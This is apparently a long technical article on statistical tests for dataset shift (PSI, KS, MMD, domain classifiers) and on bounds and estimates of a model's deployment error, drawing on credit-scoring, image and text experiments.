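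The lender's four age bands had a PSI of 0.060. With four bins, n × PSI exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time by chance. For 100 applicants, n × PSI is 6.0 and the p-value is about 0.11, so the test does not detect a shift. For 200 applicants with the same share in each band, n × PSI is 12.0 and the p-value is about 0.007.

A domain classifier provides an even simpler test. If the data have not changed, each of its predictions on held-out examples should be as likely to be right as wrong. With 100 held-out examples, half from each dataset, it must classify at least 61 correctly for a p-value below 0.05.

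The **power** of a test is the probability that it detects a real shift of a given size. If the age bands really have changed as in the example, the chi-square test detects the change about 28% of the time with 50 applicants, and about 80% of the time with 175. The best possible domain classifier for these bands is right 55% of the time, so with 100 held-out examples it would reach the required 61 correct answers only about 13% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't conclude much from a result of "no shift detected" unless they know the test's power. They can estimate it by introducing a shift of the size that matters into copies of the reference data and counting how often the test detects it.

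### Large samples and small ones

With enough data, a test detects differences too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender with 100,000 customers, 50% of them men, when it built its model. It now has the same number of customers, and 50.5% are men. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the lender would reject the hypothesis that the population is stable at any usual significance level. With 1,000 customers each time and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 75%. The PSI is 0.0001 in both cases, a thousandth of the lowest conventional limit.

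The fixed PSI limits of 0.10 and 0.25 have the opposite problem. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) ran a million simulations without shift at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million customers, using ten equal groups. PSI never reached 0.10. With ten groups, a test at the 5% level would use a limit of 0.017 for 1,000 customers and 0.0017 for 10,000.

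In another of their examples, one group has shrunk from 10% to 5% of customers and another has grown from 10% to 15%. The PSI is 0.055, which counts as stable at any sample size. With 100 customers, a PSI this high could easily arise by chance. With 1,000, chance would almost never produce it, and the lender can be sure that one risk group has halved.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1 and measured how often the index, calculated with ten groups, reached the 0.25 limit. It did so in 55% of samples of 50 borrowers, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% result as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh, since a lender who regards 0.1 as tolerable would not want an alarm. The limit is harder to defend for samples of 50, because more than half of those lenders would be told to rebuild a model over a shift well under 0.25.

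### Why PSI raises false alarms on small batches

Since n × PSI has an average of B − 1 when nothing has changed, the average PSI is about (B − 1)/n. This treats the reference shares as exact. If they come from a sample of m examples, that sample adds its own noise:

expected PSI without any shift ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

du Pisanie and colleagues credit Yurdakul and Naranjo with the underlying result, that a suitably rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. For ten bins, a batch of 50 and a very large reference set, the expected value is 0.18. If the reference set also has only 50 examples, it is 0.36, above every conventional limit.

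The 0.18 comes from chance variation in the bin counts. Fifty examples in ten equal bins average five per bin, but counts of three or seven are common. If five bins hold three examples and the other five hold seven, PSI is already 0.17.

Singh measured the effect in a simulated monitor. He drew daily batches at random from his 14-feature census data, so the underlying distribution never changed, and counted how many days out of 30 each detector raised an alarm. PSI used ten bins and a limit of 0.2. The next table compares his counts, averaged over five runs, with the formula's values for one feature with ten bins.

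| Batch size | Expected PSI without shift | Limit for a 5% false-alarm rate | Singh's alarm days out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.0 |

Theory predicts the 30 alarms at batches of 50. A single feature would exceed 0.2 on about 35% of days, so at least one of 14 features is nearly certain to exceed it on any given day. At larger batches, Singh's counts are higher than the formula predicts. Fourteen independent features with ten equal bins would give about seven alarm days at batches of 100 and practically none at 200. Rare categories in the census data probably made PSI less stable than it is with equal bins. Singh also does not state how the monitor combined 14 features into one daily alarm.

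He concludes that PSI is suitable above about 200 examples. That number depends on his bins, his features and his limit of 0.2. A lender with twenty bins would expect about twice as much noise at the same batch size.

### Testing many features at once

If a monitor tests 14 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A monitor that runs these tests daily would raise an alarm on about 15 days in a month without any shift.

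The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 14 features, the monitor reports a shift only if some feature has a p-value below 0.05/14, about 0.0036. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. This limit applies to one day's tests, so a monitor that repeats them every day needs further protection against false alarms.

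The correction reduces power. A simple test of one average that detects a shift 80% of the time at the 0.05 threshold detects it only about 46% of the time at 0.0036. Returning to 80% detection takes roughly 80% more data. The loss can be larger than necessary when features are strongly correlated, because the correction counts 14 versions of the same measurement as 14 separate chances of a false alarm.

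Singh's study examines this trade-off but is a poor guide to it. Singh writes that Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and least-squares density difference, which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. But his results table shows the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, for every test and batch size. He also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7 rather than 14. His table of detection rates has no corrected results, so it cannot support the claim that the correction reduced sensitivity.

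The uncorrected counts are suspicious too. MMD compares all 14 features in a single test, so it needs no correction on a given day, and at the 0.05 level it should have raised about 75 false alarms over the 1,500 simulated days, but it raised nine. A threshold of 0.007 would have given about ten, so the rows labelled "standard" may come from the corrected setting, which would also help to explain why MMD almost never detected the increase in people's ages. Singh is the sole author of this preprint, and until someone repeats the experiment, its PSI results, which agree with theory at least in direction, deserve more trust than its comparison of the other tests.

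### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues ran the reference experiment on how well tests detect shifts in images. They used two standard sets of small images, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They altered the test images in known ways and counted how often each method reported a shift at the 5% level when given between 10 and 10,000 altered images.

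Rabanser and colleagues altered the data by adding random noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, and by removing some or all images of one class. They also made adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a classifier fail. Most alterations came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. In the most extreme case, only one class was left and some of its images were also altered. They repeated the experiments on five random splits of the data.

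An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so most of Rabanser and colleagues' methods first reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. One way they did this was with an autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle layer that is usually trained to reconstruct its input. They tried both trained and untrained versions. They then ran either a KS test on each number, with Bonferroni correction, or a single MMD test on the whole list, using shuffling to get the p-value.

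The best method overall was **black-box shift detection**, which uses the outputs of the classifier being monitored. For each image, the classifier gives ten probabilities, one per class. The method uses a KS test to compare each probability's distribution in the reference and deployment data, and reports a shift if any p-value is below 0.05/10.

Zachary Lipton, one of the three authors, had published the idea with Yu-Xiang Wang and Alex Smola in 2018, for label shift. Under label shift, inputs within each class stay the same, so the classifier also treats each class as before. If ŷ is the predicted label, then

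P(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) P(y),

where the sum runs over the true labels y, and only P(y) can change. Take again the spam filter that flags 90% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. It flags 18.8% of all mail when 20% is spam, and 63.3% when 70% is spam. Any change in the share of spam changes the share of flagged mail, so it is enough to watch the flags. This works only if the table of probabilities P(ŷ|y), the confusion matrix, is invertible, meaning that no two different mixes of labels give the same mix of predictions. A filter that flagged spam and legitimate mail equally often would fail this condition, and its flags would reveal nothing.

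Most of the shifts in the experiment were not label shifts, so this argument did not apply to them. The method did well anyway.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted labels only, chi-square test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
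| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Each figure is the share of shifts that the method detected. The MMD rows stop at 1,000 images because the computation becomes too slow.

The domain classifier did badly with few images, partly because it has to use half of them for training. The difference between the first two rows shows how much information an evaluator loses by logging only the predicted label. For example, a noisy photograph of a dog may still get the label "dog", but with less confidence.

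Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the severe correction, which lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.00006 on raw MNIST pixels. Noise and rotation change many individual features at once, so separate tests have many chances to detect them. Joint tests are still needed for a shift like the reversed relation between two drugs, which doesn't change the distribution of any single feature.

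The averages also combine shifts with very different detection rates. Black-box shift detection caught the extreme one-class case every time with only 20 images, but it caught the weakest noise in only 10% of trials even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with a rate of 7% at 100 images and 70% at 10,000. The mildest version removes a tenth of the images of one class, which reduces that class from about 10% of the data to about 9.1%. When an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, the method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images.

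The rates of 47% and 79% are therefore specific to this mix of artificial shifts. The rate could be much lower for a hospital whose scanner has begun to produce faint noise, and much higher for one that has started to receive scans of a different organ. The ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over than the rates, though the experiment covered only small images, and text was left to future work.

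Black-box shift detection uses no deployment labels, so it also misses a swap of the labels "cat" and "dog".

### Two real shifts that did no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on the unaltered MNIST data. The tests indicated a shift between the original training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution.

Many of the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes, which helped to explain the shift. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold. The difference is real, but it is barely visible to a person, and the study's check for harm classified it as harmless.

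The second case is COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The reference data showed each object from angles between 0° and 175°, and the deployment data showed it from 180° to 355°. The tests detected a clear shift, and correctly detected none when the angles were mixed at random. Yet the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones. This result is more striking than the one for the sixes, because every deployment photograph showed a view missing from the reference data.

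To judge how harmful a shift was, the study labelled the deployment images that the domain classifier most confidently recognised as new, then measured the deployed classifier's accuracy on those images alone. It reports that this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, but acknowledges that having someone supply correct labels on demand is a strong assumption. The estimate is also deliberately pessimistic. If 1% of deployment images are blurred and the classifier fails on all of them, its accuracy on the most unusual images could be close to zero, while its overall accuracy falls by about one percentage point.

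### Testing against a tolerance

The null hypothesis of no change at all is nearly always false. Customers, patients and cameras all change a little, and a test with a large enough sample will detect these changes. Several statisticians have therefore proposed testing whether a change exceeds a stated tolerance.

du Pisanie and Visagie compare the largest relative change in any group's share with a tolerance that the lender chooses. When men go from 50% to 50.5% of customers, the largest relative change is 1%, well inside a tolerance of, say, 10%, and it stays there however many customers the lender has. Small groups are the weak point. If a group of ten people in a portfolio of 1,000 grows to twelve, its share has changed by 20%, which chance easily explains.

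The tolerance test by Potgieter and colleagues allows for chance. It uses two tolerances, the second a multiple of the first, to sort portfolios into green (keep using the model), amber (monitor it more closely) and red (rebuild it).

However, their recommended way of choosing the tolerance partly restores the oversensitivity to large samples that a tolerance is meant to prevent. They tie the tolerance to the standard error of a share, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their banking examples, it is about four percentage points for 50 borrowers in five groups, but only 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty groups. One portfolio of 10,000 gets a red rating although no group's share has moved by more than three quarters of a percentage point and its PSI is 0.0045. A lender can avoid this oversensitivity by setting the tolerance from the losses it could bear and keeping it fixed as the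 portfolio grows.

A confidence interval gives the same information without reducing it to a yes-or-no answer. For the 100,000 customers, the 95% interval for the change in the share of men runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, if the original 50% is taken as exact. A lender that knows a one-point change would have little effect can see that this shift doesn't matter. With 100 customers and the same observed change, the interval would run from about −9 to +10 points, and the lender could see that it had learned almost nothing about the size or direction of the shift.

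A tolerable change is much harder to define for images. Accuracy did not fall when the COIL-100 photographs showed objects from entirely new angles, but adversarial changes to a few pixels can make a classifier fail. A limit on the size of the change in the inputs would have to allow the new angles and still rule out the adversarial changes.

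## What does a measured distance imply about a model's error?

In an invented example, three models each have a 9% error on reference data in which 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B. In deployment, half the people belong to each group. Assuming covariate shift, each model keeps its error rate within each group.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Reference error | Deployment error |
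|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 25% | 9% | 15% |
| Second | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Third | 10% | 5% | 9% | 7.5% |

The distance between the datasets is the same for all three models. PSI is 0.42, well above the usual limit of 0.25, and the proxy A-distance is 0.6. Yet one model gets much worse, one stays the same and one improves. With two groups, the change follows a simple formula:

change in error = change in B's share × (error in B − error in A)

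A distance between inputs measures only the first factor, which is 0.3 here. The second factor depends on the model, and an evaluator can estimate it from labelled reference data.

The distance does limit how much the error can change. Error rates lie between 0 and 100%, so the second factor cannot exceed 1, and the error cannot rise by more than 30 percentage points. An evaluator who knew only the distance and the 9% reference error could conclude that the deployment error is at most 39%. Most of the theory on dataset shift consists of more general versions of this upper bound.

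### A ceiling on deployment error

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that sort inputs into two classes, and it starts from a family of models H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every model h in H satisfies

ε_dep(h) ≤ ε_ref(h) + ½d + λ

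where ε_ref(h) and ε_dep(h) are the model's errors on the reference and deployment data (the "source" and "target" in most papers).

The divergence d measures how much the shift can change the rate at which two models disagree. Half of d is the largest difference, for any pair of models in H, between their disagreement rates on the reference data and the deployment data. These rates can be estimated without labels. In the example above, two models that disagree about everyone in group B and no one else disagree on 20% of the reference data and 50% of the deployment data. If models in H can distinguish people only by group, no pair has a larger difference, so half of d is 0.3.

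The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, adding the two datasets together, that a single model in H can achieve. Call that model h*. The proof uses it as a stepping stone:

1. If h is wrong about a deployment input, then either h* is wrong about it too or h disagrees with h*. So the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the reference data.
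3. On the reference data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their reference errors.

Adding these up gives the reference error of h, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which make λ.

When the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the divergence is zero because any two models disagree as often as they did before. But each model is now wrong about the pictures it used to get right, and vice versa, so its error rates before and after the swap add up to 100% and λ is 1. The bound still holds, but only because λ accounts for the entire change.

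λ can also be large when the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. With straight lines and curved data, as in Storkey's example, one line may fit the reference data and another the deployment data, with no single line fitting both.

### Why an evaluator cannot compute λ

Computing λ requires the deployment error of h*, and therefore deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ well would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They left λ out of their experiments, which sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. They reasoned that one classifier could probably serve books, kitchenware and other products by giving weight to positive and negative words. That is plausible for reviews, but it is a judgement about the labels that can't be confirmed from the inputs alone.

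Developers sometimes reweight their training data to make them more like the deployment inputs. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this can shrink the measurable part of the bound while λ grows by any amount. A small distance after reweighting is therefore weak evidence that the model will work.

### Why the bound is too loose to forecast error

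The bound is 39% plus λ for each of the three models at the start, but their true deployment errors are 15%, 9% and 7.5%. The divergence is the same for all three because it depends on the worst pair of models in H, not on the evaluator's model. And since d and λ are never negative, the bound is never lower than the model's error on the training distribution, so it can't be used to predict an improvement.

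The bound is loose even without any shift. If the best model in H has a 9% error and the data don't change, λ is 18%, because it is the sum of that model's errors on both datasets. The bound for this model is then 27%, three times its true error.

Choosing a different H doesn't solve the problem. A family of large neural networks usually contains two models that make the same predictions on nearly all the reference data and different predictions on nearly all the deployment data, so half of d is close to 1 and the ceiling is close to or above 100%. A simpler family has a smaller d, but it may contain no model with low error on both datasets, which raises λ.

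The full theorem also has a term for sampling error:

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each dataset, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. The linear classifiers in the Amazon experiments used 1,600 words and word pairs, so v is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each product type and δ = 0.05, the term is about 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Getting it below 10 points would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results.

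Measuring d is also difficult. The domain classifier used to approximate it gives a value that is at most the true divergence, but an upper bound on the model's error needs a value that is at least the true divergence. A weak classifier can greatly underestimate the divergence, as logistic regression did on the two drugs.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 bounds of this kind. Of these, 22 had at least one term that could not be estimated without deployment labels, and none of the original papers reported a value for its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays. They built both tasks so that covariate shift held and every kind of deployment input also occurred in the reference data. Even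 under these favourable conditions, all four bounds initially exceeded 100%.

A large part of the excess came from a penalty for how far training moves a network's weights from a starting point chosen in advance. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this penalty by training briefly on part of the data to choose the starting point, then computing the bound on the rest, which made some bounds informative. Of those that needed no deployment labels, the tightest used importance weighting.

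### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses the labelled reference data to estimate the deployment error itself, rather than a ceiling on it. Each reference example gets the weight

w(x) = P_dep(x)/P_ref(x),

which is how many times more common its input is in deployment. The deployment error is then

Σ P_ref(x) w(x) e(x),

where e(x) is the probability that the model is wrong about x. The P_ref in the sum cancels the one in the weight, leaving an average over deployment inputs.

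In the three-model example, people in group A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and people in group B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the evaluator has 1,000 labelled reference examples, the first model makes 40 errors among the 800 people in A and 50 among the 200 in B. The weighted count is 40 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5 = 150, or 15% of 1,000, which matches the model's error rate on the deployment data. The same weights give 9% and 7.5% for the other two models.

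Apart from sampling error, this method is exact if P(y|x) has not changed, the reference data include every kind of input that occurs in deployment, and the weights are correct. Weighting by group also assumes that each group has the same mix of people as before. If the people in group B are now older, and the model does worse on older people, its error in B rises above 25%.

With many features, an evaluator has to estimate the weights, and can do so by training a domain classifier on equal numbers of examples from the two datasets. If the classifier gives an input a 71% chance of coming from deployment, the input's weight is 0.71/0.29, or about 2.4. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Small errors matter most near 100%, where a change in probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999.

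Large weights make the estimate unstable. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of 5,000 reference examples and 20% of deployment. Its five examples each get a weight of 200, so a single extra mistake among them raises the estimated error by four percentage points. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which is about 123 here. The evaluator has 5,000 labels, but the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 123 labelled deployment examples. In Breitholtz and Johansson's version of the bound, the largest weight multiplies the penalty for limited data. It was about 11 in both of their tasks, and they assumed that they knew the weights exactly.

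Missing support is harder to notice because a group with no reference examples doesn't appear in the sum. If 10% of a hospital's new patients are children and its reference data contain only adults, correct weights average 0.9 over the reference data instead of 1. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes this clue and estimates only the error on adults. If that error is 9%, the overall error lies between 8.1% and 18.1%, depending on how the model does on children. Narrowing this range requires labels for some of the children or an assumption about them.

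### Identical unlabelled data, different errors

Even with unlimited data and exact weights, an evaluator has to know which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, or 24% of patients overall, and the model predicts "ill" exactly when the test is positive. Of all patients, 4% are ill but test negative and 8% are healthy but test positive, so the model's error is 12%.

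Some months later, it is positive for 45%. The clinic has no new diagnoses yet, so it knows only this percentage. The rise could have several causes.

**An outbreak** would be a label shift. More patients are ill, but the test works as before. If q is the share of ill patients, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, so q is 50%. The model misses a fifth of the ill and flags a tenth of the healthy, so its error is 15.0%.

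**A change in referrals** could be a covariate shift. Suppose other doctors have started to run the test and send the clinic more of the patients who test positive. Of every 24 patients with a positive result, 16 are still ill, as before. The model is therefore wrong about a third of the 45% who test positive. It is also wrong about the 5.3% of patients with negative results who are ill, so its total error is 17.9%.

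**A faulty batch of tests** would be a concept shift. If 20% of patients are still ill and the test still detects 80% of them, it must now give a positive result for about 36% of healthy patients, so the model's error is 33%.

| Cause | Share of patients ill | Share ill among positives | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 89% | 15.0% |
| Referrals (covariate shift) | 33% | 67% | 17.9% |
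| Faulty tests (concept shift) | 20% | 36% | 33.0% |

The unlabelled data are identical in all three cases, so any distance, test or estimate computed from them gives the same result. Without any assumptions, the error could be anything from 0 to 100%, because every positive patient might be ill and every negative one healthy, or the reverse.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general condition for identifying a model's accuracy in deployment. Even if an evaluator knows the reference distribution P(x, y) and the deployment distribution P(x) perfectly, the accuracy of an arbitrary model is identifiable only if these distributions and the evaluator's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x) in deployment. Covariate shift meets this condition where the reference data cover the deployment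 inputs, because P(y|x) does not change. Label shift can also meet it, because the deployment inputs reveal the new share of each label, as the share of positives did in the outbreak example.

Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy without deployment labels works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this includes their own method. The result allows for assumptions about the model instead of the shift, such as that the model remains calibrated in deployment, but unlabelled data can't confirm those either.

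Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 90% of the clinic's patients tested positive, label shift alone could not be the cause, because only 80% would test positive even if every patient were ill. Covariate shift is compatible with any share of positives, and Breitholtz and Johansson state that it cannot be verified statistically.

A few labels help much more. If the clinic checked the diagnoses of 30 patients who tested positive, it could expect to find about 27 of them ill if the cause was an outbreak, 20 if it was a change in referrals, and 11 if it was a fault in the tests. It could also check where the new patients came from and whether it had opened a new batch of tests.

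### Newer bounds and their assumptions

More recent work has made the ceilings tighter, mostly by adding assumptions. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) bounds the error of one given model instead of every model in a family. The method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the given model on the reference data and disagree with it on the deployment data. The ceiling is the given model's error on the reference data, plus the increase in the two models' disagreement from the reference data to the deployment data, plus an allowance for sampling error. With 5,000 examples from each dataset and a 1% chance that sampling error exceeds the allowance, the allowance is about five percentage points.

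The critic stands in for the unknown correct labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the model's disagreement with the critic rises at least as much between the two datasets as its disagreement with the correct labels. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. Support for the bound therefore comes from experiments and from their argument that correct labels usually follow a fairly simple rule that wasn't designed to make the model fail. They also assume that the same rule applies to both datasets, which excludes concept shift. If only the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, no critic can increase its disagreement with the model, so the bound stays near the old error.

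Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The tighter form of the bound held in 99% of cases and differed from the true error by about 15 percentage points on average. It held in only 75% of cases for models trained to make the two datasets look alike in their embeddings, because such training also removes the differences that a critic uses. In the three-model example, a critic that disagreed with the model about everyone in group B would still give an error ceiling of 39% for each model.

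The 15-point gap is partly due to inputs that are common in both datasets, where the critic has to agree and disagree with the model at once. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, use a domain classifier to find these inputs and give less weight to disagreement on them. In their tests on models without the look-alike training, this reduced the average gap from 15 to 12 points, but the bound held in 93% of cases instead of 99%. They assume that the model's error on overlapping inputs is no higher in deployment than in the reference data. This assumption fails when the shares of familiar groups change. For example, if groups A and B both count as overlap, it implies an error of at most 9% for the first model, whose actual error is 15%.

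Both methods also depend on finding a critic that disagrees enough. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training objectives in both methods can miss the greatest possible disagreement even with unlimited data, which would make the ceiling too low. Their replacement objective found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Their analysis assumes covariate shift, and their guarantee is for critics of unlimited flexibility, whereas the critics in these experiments were mostly linear models.

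Stavropoulos instead changes how the developer trains the model. This removes the model's own reference error from the ceiling, leaving a divergence and λ. When the data have not changed and the best model has a 9% error, the ceiling falls from 27% to 18%. He notes that no bound can avoid λ in the worst case. He builds on work in which a learning algorithm may return no model if it cannot certify one for the new inputs.

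A bound that covers concept shift needs some other source of information about the labels. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use labelled examples from both datasets. They use optimal transport to match reference inputs mostly with nearby deployment inputs, then compare the labels of each matched pair, which is possible even if the datasets share no inputs. They assume that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the model's output, and that the loss is similarly smooth. Because the method needs deployment labels, it is less useful for forecasting error than for measuring how much of the shift is in the inputs and how much is in the labels.

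## How well have distances predicted losses in accuracy?

No formula can convert every distance into a loss of accuracy, because the same shift can affect two models differently. A distance could still be a useful predictor if, among the shifts that occur in practice, larger distances usually come with larger losses. Researchers have mostly tested this by experiment, with mixed results.

### The standard experiment

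A researcher trains a model on one labelled dataset and tests it on several others, recording each one's distance from the training data and the loss in accuracy. She fits a line through these points, uses it to predict the loss on a dataset she left out from that dataset's distance, and compares the prediction with the true loss. If the loss was 2 percentage points at a distance of 0.7 and 8 points at 0.9, the line predicts 5 points at 0.8.

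Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, ran a large version of this experiment on text. They collected reviews from 21 Amazon product categories, the business-review site Yelp and the film site IMDB, and trained a model on each collection to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Testing each of the 23 models on the other 22 collections gave 506 pairs of training and test collections. Their second task, part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), used eight collections, which gave 56 pairs.

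A separate line relating accuracy loss to distance was fitted for each training collection. Losses generally grew with distance, but the trend differed between collections, so an evaluator can't assume that a line fitted to someone else's model will apply to their own.

Two of the measures came from domain classifiers. One classifier took the text as input, and the other took the embeddings from the last layer of the model under test. Others used the drop in the model's average confidence, with and without calibration. Another method, reverse classification, uses the model to label the new data. The researcher then trains a second model on those labels and tests it on the original data.

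The table gives the average error of the predicted losses, in percentage points. The last column comes from a variant of the review experiment with irrelevant tags added to the text.

| Basis of the prediction | Reviews | Tagging | Reviews with an irrelevant tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the other datasets | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Domain classifier on the text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Domain classifier on the model's embeddings | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
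| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 1.08 | 3.63 |
| Drop in confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Drop in calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |

On reviews, every measure predicted losses much better than guessing the average loss did, and the best cut the error by more than half. On tagging, three of the six measures Elsahar and Gallé tried did worse than the guess, and the best improved on it by less than 0.2 points. These figures contradict their statement that all their measures improved significantly on the guess. The losses in tagging varied so little that there was not much to predict, and each line was fitted to only about six data points.

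An average error of 2.15 points is good for a method that needs no labels from the new dataset. But it does need labels from many other datasets, which Elsahar and Gallé acknowledge is a considerable requirement. They found that the error became acceptable with only three labelled collections besides the training one, but each collection had 1,000 labelled test reviews. If a model is right about 85% of the time, a random sample of about 175 labelled reviews from the new collection would also estimate its accuracy with an average error of 2.15 points.

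In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on a small labelled sample from the new domain was a surprisingly strong baseline, especially when the developer knew little about the shift in advance.

### A large distance that has no effect on the model's task

Elsahar and Gallé also tested what happens when two datasets differ in a way irrelevant to the task. They put one tag at the start of every training review and a different tag at the start of every review from the new collection. The tags carry no information about whether a review is positive, but they let a domain classifier separate the two collections perfectly.

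The classifier that took the text as input now gave the maximum distance for every pair. When every distance is the same, a fitted line can only predict the average loss, so its error in the table is 4.35 points, the same as for the guess.

The classifier on the model's embeddings did slightly worse than the guess. This surprised Elsahar and Gallé, who had expected a model trained on sentiment to discard the tag. When they varied the number of layers, they found the problem mainly in very shallow models. Deeper models seemed to learn to ignore the tag by the last layer. The tag hardly affected confidence, presumably because it didn't change the model's answers.

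Real datasets contain such tags too. Elsahar and Gallé give the example of a collection of newsgroup messages, where the "To:" line identifies the newsgroup but is arguably irrelevant to a model that extracts names from the text.

### Vocabulary, grammar and meaning

One response is to replace a single overall distance with several, each measuring one kind of change. Chang and colleagues did this for text, scoring each example separately for vocabulary, structural and semantic drift from the training data.

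For vocabulary drift, they take the content words in an example, such as its nouns and verbs, and average

−ln P(w),

where P(w) is the share of content words in the training data that are the word w. A word that makes up one in 1,000 content words scores 6.9, and one that makes up one in 100,000 scores 11.5. Structural drift is a similar average over parts of speech. It is high when a sentence has, say, a verb where the four preceding parts of speech would rarely lead to one in the training data. For semantic drift, they compare the embeddings of a word in the new example with the embeddings of the same word in the training data. A language model that has not yet been trained on the task produces these embeddings.

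Drift scores for single examples remove the need for many labelled datasets. Chang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on labelled test examples from the model's training domain. The regression uses an example's drift scores to predict the probability that the model gets it right. Averaging these probabilities over a new dataset gives a predicted accuracy.

They tested this on Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015 (testing models only on later years), and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. In the next table, 100% is the error from assuming accuracy does not change. The row for guessing the average loss is calculated from the means and standard deviations that Chang and colleagues report.

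| Basis of the prediction | Product categories | Later years | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average loss (calculated) | 70% | 94% | 85% |
| JS divergence of word frequencies | 98% | 106% | 119% |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift | 52% | 85% | 81% |
| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 82% | 237% | 142% |

The three drift scores together predicted losses better than any measure from earlier work. They also did better than assuming no loss, but much of this advantage disappears when the alternative is to assume the average loss, particularly for language inference. The comparison with the average loss is a little unfair, since an evaluator with labels from only one domain doesn't know the average loss on others. The losses were small, averaging 1.0 point across product categories, 0.2 points across years and 1.8 points in language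 inference. In many cases accuracy rose, for example when a model trained on fiction was tested on government documents.

Jensen–Shannon divergence did badly here, although it has done better on whole datasets. Chang and colleagues credit Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues (2021) with showing that such distances can predict the loss in accuracy when a model moves to a new dataset. A single review is a much harder case because it contains only a few of the words in the training data, so most of its word frequencies are zero.

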